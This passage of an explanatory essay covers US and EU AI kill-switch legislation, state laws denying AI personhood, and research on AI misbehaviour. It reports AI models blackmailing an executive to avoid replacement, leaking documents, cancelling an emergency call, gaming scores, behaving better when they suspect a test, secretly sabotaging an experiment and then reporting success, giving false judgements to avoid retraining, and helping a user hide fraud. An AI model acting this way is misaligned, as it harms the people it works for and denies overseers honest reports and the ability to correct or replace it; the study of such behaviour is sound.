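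Those limits also mean that the bill could not have been used for the June withdrawal. Lieu's office presents that withdrawal as the other recent incident the bill addresses, but strong hacking ability is not on the list of covered incidents. The Secretary could not have ordered anything unless the models had caused great damage, hidden something or escaped control. The bill therefore appears to cover neither of the cases its sponsors used to explain it. A future administration that wanted to withdraw a model for its abilities alone would probably use export law again.

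### Open weights

A shutdown order works best against a company that keeps its weights private. In July, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2. If the US government had ordered the model's developer to shut it down, the developer could not have stopped Hugging Face's copy.

Developers who publish their weights feared that an earlier draft of SB 1047 would make them responsible for stopping copies they could not reach. The final version covered only models that the developer controlled, which was fair to developers but left out everyone else's copies. H.R. 9917 has a similar limit, since it applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something like it. A large cloud company that rents out an open model could meet the definition and receive an order, but a criminal gang running the model on its own servers would not. The bill requires the Secretary to consider how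 companies release their weights when updating the definitions, but a new definition couldn't retrieve copies already released.

The European clause handles open models better in one way, because the duty is tied to the system rather than to the original developer. If an employer uses hiring software built on an open model, its staff must still be able to stop that software. The clause does not help against a person who wants the model to do harm, because that person would not press the button. In that case the useful control comes earlier, when the developer decides whether to publish the weights, and none of these shutdown provisions covers that decision.

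### Services that depend on the model

Shutting down a model does more damage when more people rely on it. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern for businesses. In November 2026 a series of computer outages disrupted email, banking and air travel in the United States. Officials found no cyber attack, and no shutdown order was involved, but the outages showed how quickly problems in a few computer systems can affect everyone else.

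H.R. 9917 deals with this better than its title suggests, since it mentions backups and earlier versions of a model, but it treats critical infrastructure unevenly. The Secretary has to consider the risk to infrastructure when writing the rules on what companies must be able to do, while an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident. A Secretary in a hurry could meet that requirement without asking which hospitals use the model. SB 1047 applied the requirement when it matters, by making the developer consider infrastructure when carrying out the shutdown.

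An earlier version is also a poor backup if it has the same fault. OpenAI shut down a whole family of models after the July attack, presumably because it could not assume that only one of them was affected. A customer who needs to keep working through a shutdown would be safer with another company's model, or with staff who can do the job by hand.

### Wrongful orders

Charles's headline, which warns that the government could shut down AI "on a whim", overstates the bill, because the Secretary has to determine that an incident has occurred. But the Secretary has to consult the other two officials without needing their agreement, and the bill defines an incident broadly. The definition would probably cover the two OpenAI agents that disabled their own monitoring in October 2026, if OpenAI was also selling the models they ran on, even though nobody reported any damage. The bill could therefore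 give the government power over a minor incident in everyday work but not over the much more serious one in July.

The proportionality requirement is the main protection here. A court would probably reject a nationwide shutdown ordered because one agent had turned off an alert, but a ruling could take months, and the model would stay off in the meantime unless the court suspended the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and no procedure for restarting a model. It also offers no compensation if the Secretary turns out to have been wrong, so a company that lost 19 days of sales, as Anthropic did in June, would have to bear the loss itself.

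Kennedy avoids this problem by leaving the decision to the company. But a company loses money whenever it stops a popular model, so it may hesitate. Its staff may also not know anything is wrong. H.R. 9917 at least lets someone outside the company act if the company does not. A time limit on orders, renewable with fresh evidence, would reduce the damage from a mistaken order without removing that safeguard.

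### The bills in December 2026

By the beginning of December, neither chamber had passed either bill. H.R. 9917 was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, and Paul's objection had stopped Kennedy's attempt to pass his bill quickly. Kennedy blamed his fellow Republicans, telling Fox News there was "no appetite in my caucus" for action. Senators of both parties had predicted this. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, told the Associated Press that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment" (quoted in Stanciuc 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*).

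The November elections improved the House bill's prospects. Democrats won both chambers, and on 18 November House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. He wants Congress to pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January. If it doesn't, the bill will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it. President Trump has threatened to veto Democratic legislation, but he has also spoken in favour of a kill switch. The Future of Life Institute publicly agreed with him in *Trump's support for an AI kill switch*.

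## Blackmail experiments and the machine that resents its makers

A kill switch serves the same purpose whatever makes a machine dangerous, and neither of the kill-switch bills in Congress depends on the machine having a motive. Dangerous machines in films nearly always have one, such as revenge or a wish for freedom. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments that looked very much like a scene from one of those films. Commercial AI models blackmailed an executive after receiving information that the executive was about to replace them.

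The picture of a resentful machine combines three claims: that the machine is sentient, that it has feelings about its makers, and that those feelings cause the harm. But a machine might be sentient and content, or do great damage while experiencing nothing. The main technical accounts of loss of control require only that a system choose actions by how well they serve an aim that differs from what its operators want.

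### How an ordinary aim leads to resistance

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being turned off and try to get more resources, because both would help it win. Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in 2012. He thought a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that almost any final goal would give it reasons to pursue the instrumental goals of staying in operation, keeping its final goal unchanged, improving its abilities and acquiring resources.

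Suppose an agent's only aim is to get 100 reports filed. There is a 30 per cent chance that its managers will replace it halfway through with a system that files none. The agent can leave its managers alone, or it can block the replacement. Blocking it takes as long as filing five reports.

- If it leaves them alone, it can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85 reports.
- If it blocks the replacement, it can expect 95.

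Blocking is better by ten reports, and the answer would be the same if the agent were producing vaccines or paper clips. Nothing in the calculation represents fear or anger. But if the new system would file the other 50 reports, leaving the managers alone yields all 100 while blocking still yields 95, so the agent has no reason to resist.

A model can acquire an aim that conflicts with its operators' wishes from training as well as from instructions. Developers train a model by rewarding its outputs, and several different aims can earn the same rewards. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still played skilfully but often ran past it to the end, because it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

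*Reward hacking* is a related failure, in which a system scores well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and the boat circled, hitting the same bonus targets repeatedly, because this earned more points than finishing the race. The agents that looked for a way to fool the scoring of OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 did something similar, with much worse consequences.

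### The email agent at Summit Bridge

In Anthropic's main scenario, a model handles email for a fictional company called Summit Bridge. Its instructions usually include a goal, such as serving American interests. The messages it reads show that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will wipe the model at 5 p.m. and install one with different goals. They also show that he is having an affair.

The study covered 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent, VentureBeat reported. The researchers also changed the scenario to find out which parts of it mattered. The law professor Peter Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, describes the main variations:

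| Situation | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Threat of replacement, and conflicting goals | Five leading models blackmailed in 79 to 96 per cent of runs |
| Threat of replacement by a model with the same goals | Models still blackmailed |
| Conflicting goals, no threat of replacement | All 16 leaked secret documents at least sometimes, in 4 to 100 per cent of runs |
| Neither | No blackmail, and a single leak by one model |

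Fear and resentment do not easily explain the leaks. A company had changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's assigned goal, and an apparent competitor asked for the company's confidential plans. The researchers made it clear that the model would not be replaced for refusing and would gain nothing by helping. Even so, the conflict of goals was enough to make some models leak the plans. GPT-4.1 did so in at least 99 per cent of runs, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in only 4 per cent.

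The blackmail over a replacement with the same goals is more puzzling. In the example of the reports, an agent whose successor would finish the job had nothing to gain by resisting. Claude Opus 4 gave one possible reason in its written reasoning, that the new model's priorities "cannot be verified". That could be sensible under uncertainty. But it then wrote "Self-preservation is critical", which is also what a computer in a film would say in this situation.

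The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. The model may behave better when it thinks someone is watching, but the experiment can't establish this, because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote and did not assign the belief at random. Cautious reasoning might have made the model more likely both to suspect a test and to behave well. The gap is a good reason to distrust a clean test result, but it doesn't show how often the model would blackmail anyone in real use.

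### A scenario built like a plot

Critics objected that the researchers had written most of a thriller and left the models to finish it. The researchers were open about how much work this took. Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, described going through hundreds of prompts (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*). The team made the chief executive unreachable, had other employees try and fail to change Johnson's mind, and set an imminent deadline for the replacement. Fortune (2025) pointed out that an earlier version of the test had left Claude only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail.

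The most extreme scenario traps Johnson in an overheated server room that is running out of oxygen. The model can cancel the automatic call to the emergency services, and most of the models tested did so in more than half of their runs. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a post named after the study, the programmer Simon Willison highlighted the researchers' admission that their prompts might have had a "Chekhov's gun" effect. Chekhov advised playwrights that a gun on the wall in the first act should go off later, and an affair mentioned in a short set of emails similarly looks like a detail put there to be used.

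The harshest critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, called the whole approach "deeply, offensively unserious" and rewrote the scenario to make it more realistic, with more professional characters and an ordinary switch from one company's model to another's. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in only one of 30 runs but schemed to prevent the switch in about half of them, which nostalgebraist found more alarming than the original results. The model's behaviour then changed greatly when nostalgebraist removed one line telling it to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Lynch replied that in the original study the behaviour continued without that line.

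Evan Hubinger of Anthropic accepted that the scenarios were unrealistic and that the models were probably continuing them as if they were stories. He replied that the study only set out to prove that such behaviour exists, and that models Anthropic had trained not to blackmail people should not do it even in a situation that reads like fiction. This is a good answer to the charge that the experiment was pointless, because a model in real use will sometimes receive odd and dramatic emails, and it should not respond by acting like a fictional villain.

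The study is weaker evidence that films were right about AI if the models blackmailed Johnson partly because they had learned from stories that a threatened computer does such things. In that case, the films would have helped produce the behavior, so its resemblance to them is not independent evidence.

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (2025), compares research on AI "scheming" to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers credited the animals with too many human traits, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. A single vivid blackmail email can easily lead people to make the first two mistakes. The control runs are a partial defence against this criticism, because they show that the behaviour depended on the threat or the conflict of goals, whether or not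 it is called scheming.

### The scenarios in 2026

By 2026 the best-known scenarios no longer produced harmful behaviour in many of the newest models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran two of them. Every model clearly refused to steal files for a competitor, and in the blackmail scenario every answer was either a refusal or hit the length limit partway through what looked like one. In another rerun, with 22 models, the latest from Anthropic and OpenAI behaved harmfully in at most 1 per cent of runs, even when told that no human would review their actions. But Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed in 95 per cent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 94 per cent.

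A score of zero is also less reassuring than it looks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often identified the situation as a test in its written reasoning, according to CivAI's *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure*. Newer models' training data may also include accounts of the study, which was widely covered online when companies collected that data. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test would need harder, less public scenarios.

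Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 on situations much like the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's account of how it tackled the problem, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this model still misbehaved far more often than its successors in situations unlike those in its training. They stopped training models directly on scenarios like the test because this mostly improved the test score.

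### Written reasons and inner states

Many of the blackmailing models wrote that they had to survive. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such sentences made any difference. They took written reasoning that had led to blackmail in four models, including DeepSeek-R1. They then removed a sentence and had the model continue from that point 100 times. If the model later returned to the same idea, they removed it again.

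Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove from the models' reasoning, and the models blackmailed almost as often without them. The measured effect was between 0.001 and 0.003, where 0 means no change in the spread of outcomes. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Johnson about the affair, had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suspect that the sentences about survival were mostly a justification added to a decision that came from elsewhere. But their experiment concerns what the models wrote, and something inside a model can affect its behaviour without appearing in its reasoning.

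In April 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported finding patterns of activity inside one model that correspond to emotions, such as joy or desperation. They could *steer* the model by strengthening one of these patterns while it worked. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate and strengthening the "calm" one lowered it, CMOtech reports. In a separate experiment on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, steering along a scale from desperate to calm also raised and lowered the rate of blackmail.

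The researchers changed the pattern themselves and left everything else alone, so the result is evidence about causes, unlike the models' own explanations. It supports a limited version of the claim that feelings cause the harm, namely that something in the model that corresponds to desperation makes blackmail more likely. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* uses the phrase "functional feelings", which is fair as long as the emphasis stays on "functional".

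Steering experiments don't show whether the model experiences anything. A system trained to predict human writing has to keep track of emotions, because a desperate character acts differently from a calm one. It could represent desperation as it represents the rules of chess, without feeling it, and that representation could still affect what it does next. It might also feel something. Stanford's Luo Lab considers it debatable whether these results teach us anything about emotions in biological brains.

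The results also offer little support for resentment as the motive. The researchers had written a scenario that left the model no good way out, and desperation is a response to that kind of situation. It doesn't require any resentment of Anthropic.

### When stories become training data

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents, a stage called *pretraining*. These documents include novels, film summaries, news and technical papers about dangerous AI. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and behave well. When the model is later told "You are an AI assistant", it may draw on all of this to infer how an AI assistant would act. *The Terminator* could therefore influence a real machine even if nobody took the film seriously.

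Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a fairly small model (6.9 billion weights), varying only the material about AI in the training text. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, including villains such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus many machine-written documents, about 1 per cent of the total. One version's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

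The researchers then put each model into thousands of short situations and had it choose between two actions. In one, it is designing its own successor and can make the new model loyal either to its developers or to itself. They had written no extra documents about a separate set of questions, taken from textbooks, so that they could check whether the effect spread. The figures are for the models before any further training:

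| What the model read | Bad choices, situations the documents covered | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most AI content | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI made the models' choices worse overall, while text about good AI improved them a lot. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. With two options, random guessing would give a bad choice half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent are both close to chance, and the extra bad examples had no effect on the textbook questions.

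The effect of good examples lasted through later training. Once every model had received the same further training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one that had read about well-behaved AI still chose badly 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary one. The model given extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, which is surprising if bad examples simply make models behave worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model shown a lot of bad behaviour early on might be easier to train out of it.

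These experiments also did not isolate the effect of fiction. The filter removed stories, news and technical writing, and the added documents included science fiction, research papers and lectures. Tice and colleagues based their questions on blog posts, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. If models learn bad behaviour from what people write about AI, they may also learn it from writing that warns about that behaviour.

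### What Anthropic concluded, and rival explanations

Anthropic has been more definite about the source of the blackmail. It said on X that it believed the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", Euronews (2026) reported. Its technical account is more careful. Kutasov and colleagues began with three possible explanations:

- Anthropic had accidentally rewarded such behaviour while training the model to be helpful and harmless.
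- The behaviour was a side effect of training for other abilities.
- The safety training had not covered situations like this, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They now think the last is largely right. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools and could not act on its own. They believe the model took the scenario for "the beginning of a dramatic story" and behaved as an AI in such a story would. In a related test, in which the model could sabotage cancer research, it behaved worse if the AI in the scenario had any name other than Claude, as if a different name let it play a different character. Training on stories about admirable AI systems reduced bad behaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail.

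This is decent evidence that pretraining matters, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the problem. Training on stories about good AI could help whatever the cause. Training without fiction worked at least as well. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, and its average rate of bad behaviour across three tests fell from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent.

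The case against the other two explanations also has a gap. Kutasov and colleagues argue that if rewards had caused the blackmail, more training with rewards should have increased it, but instead reduced it. But the extra training was aimed at making the model harmless, so it provides little evidence about the effect of rewarding a model for finishing difficult programming tasks by whatever means it can find.

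The blackmail may also have an instrumental explanation. A capable model can work out from the emails that blackmail would keep it running, even if its training data never mentioned HAL. It could have learned about blackmail from stories about people, which are full of affairs and threats and which nobody filtered out. In the *Alignment Pretraining* experiment, the model trained on very little text about AI still chose badly 31 per cent of the time in the situations the added documents covered.

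These explanations can all be partly true. The leaks that occurred without a threat of replacement best fit the instrumental account, because only the model's goal was at stake. Blackmail to prevent replacement by a model with the same goals fits the story-based account somewhat better. In October 2026 Silicon Canals corrected an article that had presented science fiction as the proven cause, calling it the researchers' preferred hypothesis instead. The correction added that the research gives no grounds for holding novelists responsible.

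### Better stories

If the text a model is trained on affects its behaviour, developers can remove examples of AI behaving badly or add examples of it behaving well. Adding good examples works better, at least in the small models that Tice and colleagues trained. Most of the benefit came from adding the documents in the last tenth of pretraining, so a company would not have to start again. The models' average score across seven tests of general ability fell by at most four percentage points.

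Anthropic has tried this with fiction, generating about 12,000 stories in which an AI handles difficult situations well. Many are ordinary awkward conversations with users, and the narration describes how the AI makes decisions, deals with criticism and keeps its composure. Adding these stories to training documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, reduced bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In the best result for documents and stories together, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the stories needed to emphasise psychological health, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked as well.

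Language models wrote all of those stories. Human writers could supply some too, but it would take many writers to produce that much text. Models read text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens. Anthropic's 12,000 stories contained about 30 million tokens, the length of about 230 novels. Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens of good examples to the main part of pretraining, the length of about 38,000 novels.

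Fiction by human authors may have more effect on human readers. In *How new science fiction could help us improve AI*, Hilden reports on researchers who want stories that help people imagine AI serving human goals. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute says every article about the group's early work on AI risk came with a Terminator. She says people imagine a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", although real systems have "no malevolence". Nina Beguš, a researcher at Berkeley, proposes a discipline called the "artificial humanities" because she thinks technologists should not bear such a great responsibility for these technologies alone.

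New stories would not solve the whole problem. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. A model could be trained on thousands of stories about honest machines and still learn to fool the scorer if doing so raised its reward.

### Harm without anger

Films about resentful machines are right that a system's aims can conflict with those of the people who run it, and that the system may then act against them. In one real case, a volunteer who maintains a popular programming library rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, treat the incident as a warning sign. The attack looks like spite, and a person who did this would probably be angry, but it can be explained by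 the fact that the rejection kept the agent from finishing its task.

Most of the failures that Lynch and colleagues found in their own simulations look nothing like anger. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked in an AI laboratory and had ethical objections to an experiment on another model. It secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. If it had any motive familiar from films, it was concern for the other model. In the run described in most detail, it reported afterwards that everything had gone well, and admitted the interference only when the project leader asked very precise questions.

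In another experiment, Claude models judged whether a different model had obeyed its instructions. The correct answer was no, because that model had refused on ethical grounds. When told that this answer would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 86 per cent of the time. When the researchers reversed the consequence, the rate fell to 17 per cent. The false answers looked exactly like honest ones, so an engineer watching for hostility would have found none.

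A model can cause harm without any conflict with its user. GPT-5.5, working on the laptop of a fictional company founder, helped him hide a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. In 13 of 20 runs, it altered or created company records that could conceal the evidence. In some runs it instead warned the investors without permission, which could also do serious damage if it had misjudged him. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, so these rates don't measure how often such things happen in practice.

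If Gemini's sabotage happened in real use, it would probably count as an incident under H.R. 9917, the House kill-switch bill, because the model was pursuing a goal of its own. GPT-5.5 was doing what its user had asked, so its help with the fraud would probably count only if the losses reached $100 million.

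## Laws on machine sentience and personhood

A machine has to be sentient to feel resentment, and some legislators have written about machine sentience in laws and bills. More have written about *legal personhood*, the status of holding rights and duties in law. Legal personhood is separate from sentience, though people easily confuse them. A dog is sentient but is not a legal person. Companies feel nothing, but the law treats them as persons that can own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits because this is useful to people.

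In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that some robots might one day become a kind of legal person. Since 2022 several American states have passed laws ruling this out. In both places, much of the argument has been about who pays when a machine causes damage.

### Electronic persons

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution that members adopted on 16 February 2017, begins with stories. Its first recital, or statement of reasons, mentions Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion, "the story of Prague's Golem", in which a rabbi brings a clay figure to life, and "the robot of Karel Čapek", from *R.U.R.*

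Another recital deals with the laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov invented for his short stories. A robot must not injure a human being, must obey orders unless that would cause injury, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two laws. The members treated these laws as "directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots", because nobody can turn them into machine code. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study commissioned by Parliament's legal affairs committee, Nevejans (2016) objected that Asimov had kept his laws vague to make better plots and had meant them to bind robots, not people.

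The European Parliament committee's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) warned that AI could surpass human intelligence within a few decades and threaten humanity's ability to control it, and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species". It also directed Asimov's laws at designers only until robots "become or are made self-aware", which seemed to imply that the laws would then apply to the robots themselves. The final text still calls for humans to keep control of intelligent machines, but it mentions only a long-term possibility that AI could surpass us. The members removed a line about self-awareness that was better suited to fiction, but they also removed the draft's clearest warning about loss of control.

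The resolution asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study ways of compensating people harmed by robots. It listed six options, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last was electronic personality, under which the most sophisticated robots might "in the long run" become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The concern was that if a robot goes on learning after its sale, a victim may be unable to trace an accident to anybody's mistake, and then nobody pays. For the time being, the members wrote, responsibility had to lie with a human.

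These robots also needed bodies, since the resolution's definition of a smart robot includes "at least a minor physical support". The Oxford Martin School pointed out that a robot's autonomy comes from its software, which can be in the cloud or in another country. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would not have met the definition.

The clause on kill switches is one of 13 items in a model licence for robot designers, annexed to the resolution. It tells designers to include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" consistent with reasonable design objectives, but doesn't specify who should use the switch or when. Two other ideas in the resolution are more useful. A "black box" would record what an advanced robot did and the logic behind its decisions, and a principle of reversibility would let users undo a robot's last actions. Both would help with today's software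 agents without requiring a robot to be a person. But they got little attention. Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) regretted that most press reports had put personhood in the headline.

### The experts' letter and the Commission's answer

Nevejans, a French law lecturer, then wrote an open letter to the Commission. By April 2018, more than 150 experts in fields such as robotics, law and medicine had signed it, Euronews reported. They called the new status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and said that Parliament's view of robots was "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements". They also accused Parliament of "a superficial understanding" of how robots learn, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*.

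*Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018), written by a signatory when the letter had 257 signatures, explains the legal objections. If a robot became a person in the way a human is, it might acquire human rights, which the signatories considered contrary to the European Convention on Human Rights. The other existing model is the company, but a company can act only because people act for it. Nevejans had argued in her study that robot personhood achieves nothing if a person acts for the robot in the same way.

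The letter cites science fiction to criticise the proposal, and the claim that fiction shaped the proposal comes from its opponents. Nevejans's own study partly contradicts that claim. She thought that supporters had a fanciful picture of robots from novels and films, but she also acknowledged that the draft did not tie personhood to consciousness and had a "simple operational objective", to make robots liable. The proposal does invite the accusation by opening with Frankenstein. Nevejans joked about a farm robot demanding leave and a care robot demanding a salary, but she was responding to the draft, which gave electronic persons "specific rights and obligations". The final version of that clause mentions only their responsibility for damage.

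The Commission did not take up electronic personality and instead set up an independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. The group's report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), concluded that electronic personality was unnecessary. A legal person without assets cannot pay damages, so each machine would need its own money. Suppose a self-driving car has a fund of €1 million and causes €3 million of injuries. If the victims can claim only against the car, they lose €2 million. If they can also claim against the company behind it, the car's personhood gains them nothing. Someone would have to put up the money for a fund large enough to pay in full, just as someone pays for insurance now.

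The experts preferred to hold the *operator* liable, meaning the person who controls the risk and who benefits from the machine. For technology that could cause significant harm in public places, they thought the operator should pay even when not at fault. This answers the worry about robots that learn, because the victim would not have to prove that anyone made a mistake.

Parliament changed its mind in 2020, when members adopted *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. It now thought it "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. VUB's *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* argues that this was a mistake and quotes the annex's statement that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". The EU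 has since extended its product liability rules to software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new rules into national law.

### Nine American states

Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, writes in The Regulatory Review (*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*) that at least nine states have laws or bills denying AI legal personhood. Only some of these measures also declare that AI has no inner life.

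| State | What the text does | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, animals, objects and the environment | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies personhood to AI | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Denies personhood to AI and much else, including land, plants and weather | Law since 2024 |
| Oklahoma | Denies personhood to AI | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
| Washington, South Carolina | Deny personhood to 11 categories, with definitions from Utah's law | Bills |
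| Missouri | Has the same list of 11, and an act declaring AI "non-sentient" | Bills |
| Tennessee | Denies personhood to AI | Bill |
| Ohio | Declares AI nonsentient and denies it personhood | In a House committee, late November 2026 |

At the end of June 2026, The Regulatory Review still listed only Idaho, North Dakota and Utah as having enacted such laws. By then the regular sessions in Oklahoma, Washington, South Carolina, Missouri and Tennessee had ended, so sponsors of any bills that had not passed will have to reintroduce them in 2027. Ohio's two-year session ends on 31 December.

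Denying AI legal personhood is different from declaring it nonsentient. A legislature can decide who counts as a legal person, much as it decides who may vote, but it cannot decide whether something has experiences. Idaho and Utah deny personhood to animals, and nobody takes this to mean that dogs feel no pain. A declaration that AI is nonsentient is a factual claim that could turn out to be false.

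### Ohio's House Bill 469

Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican, introduced Ohio's bill in September 2025. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* has twelve sections:

| Section | Provision |
|---|---|
| 1 | Defines AI as any software or machine that can simulate humanlike thinking, even by fixed rules |
| 2 | Declares AI nonsentient "for all purposes" of state law, and denies it personhood and consciousness |
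| 3 | Voids any marriage between an AI and a human or another AI |
| 4 | Bars AI from serving as a company's director, officer or manager |
| 5 | Bars AI from owning or controlling property, and assigns its assets to the people responsible for it |
| 6 | Makes the owner or user responsible for any harm, and the developer or manufacturer liable for defects |
| 7 | Requires owners to supervise AI that could affect welfare, property or public safety |
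| 8 | Voids any attempt to hold an AI itself liable |
| 9 | Tells developers, manufacturers and owners to give priority to safety, and allows for regular evaluations |
| 10 | Stops companies from escaping liability by calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" |
| 11 | Lets victims reach a parent company only in certain cases, such as a subsidiary deliberately left short of money |
| 12 | Requires owners or developers to report incidents involving serious injury, death or major property damage |

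The drafting of H.B. 469 is rough. Strohacker (2025) notes in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, the official summary for legislators, that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term. Section 6 has a worse problem because the definition of an owner includes anyone who "creates" an AI system. A developer could therefore be responsible for all harm as an owner but only for defects as a developer.

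Nearly all of these rules would work without the declaration about sentience in section 2. A court could void a marriage to software, reject software as a director or make an owner pay for an accident without deciding whether the software is sentient.

The House Technology and Innovation Committee, which Claggett chairs, held three hearings in the autumn of 2025. The Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* (2025) lists Claggett and five other witnesses. The only one who opposed the bill was David Edmonson of TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies. According to Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), TechNet complained that the definition could cover "any data-driven or rules-based software", and that existing law already deals with defective products. The group also described the liability rules as "an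 existential risk" to developers.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI supported the bill because, without it, a company could deploy a system, let it cause harm and blame its "AI agent". He also defended the ban on AI marriage because a spouse can make medical and financial decisions for a partner.

Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, liked the bill but wanted changes. As written, it would cover spellcheckers and satellite navigation. He disagreed with TechNet about existing law, because product liability generally doesn't apply to software. He asked for an exemption for open-source developers, and he wanted the bill's main term changed from "sentience" to "consciousness" because animals are sentient but nobody regards them as rational decision-makers.

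If a sentient animal can't be responsible for damage, then sentience is not what makes anyone responsible, and a bill about responsibility doesn't need to mention it. Scott did not draw this conclusion. Changing the word to "consciousness" would not help much, because courts routinely hold companies liable even though companies are not conscious.

Claggett promised amendments and a tighter definition of AI. A year later, the Ohio General Assembly's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* still showed the original text, with the bill pending in the committee he chairs.

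### What the sponsors want

Liability is the most common reason given for denying AI personhood. Claggett wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, said in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that companies should not be able to shift blame for accidents onto the AI, and that AI deserves no more rights than a hammer.

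Both men also mention people who want to marry chatbots. Claggett calls that part of his bill "amusing", but after a hearing he took out his phone to show a report that a woman in Japan had just married an AI.

Religion is another reason for these laws. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have an inner life, Claggett answered "imago dei", the doctrine that God made humans in his own image. He said that a donkey that could speak would still not be human. In Idaho, Tammy Nichols wrote in an email to the law professor Sital Kalantry that natural rights come from human dignity and "the Creator—not algorithms". In *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Kalantry (2025) found that legislators in Idaho and Utah treated being genetically human as the test of personhood, which also fitted their laws protecting embryos. But both states still recognise companies as persons, even though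 companies don't meet that test.

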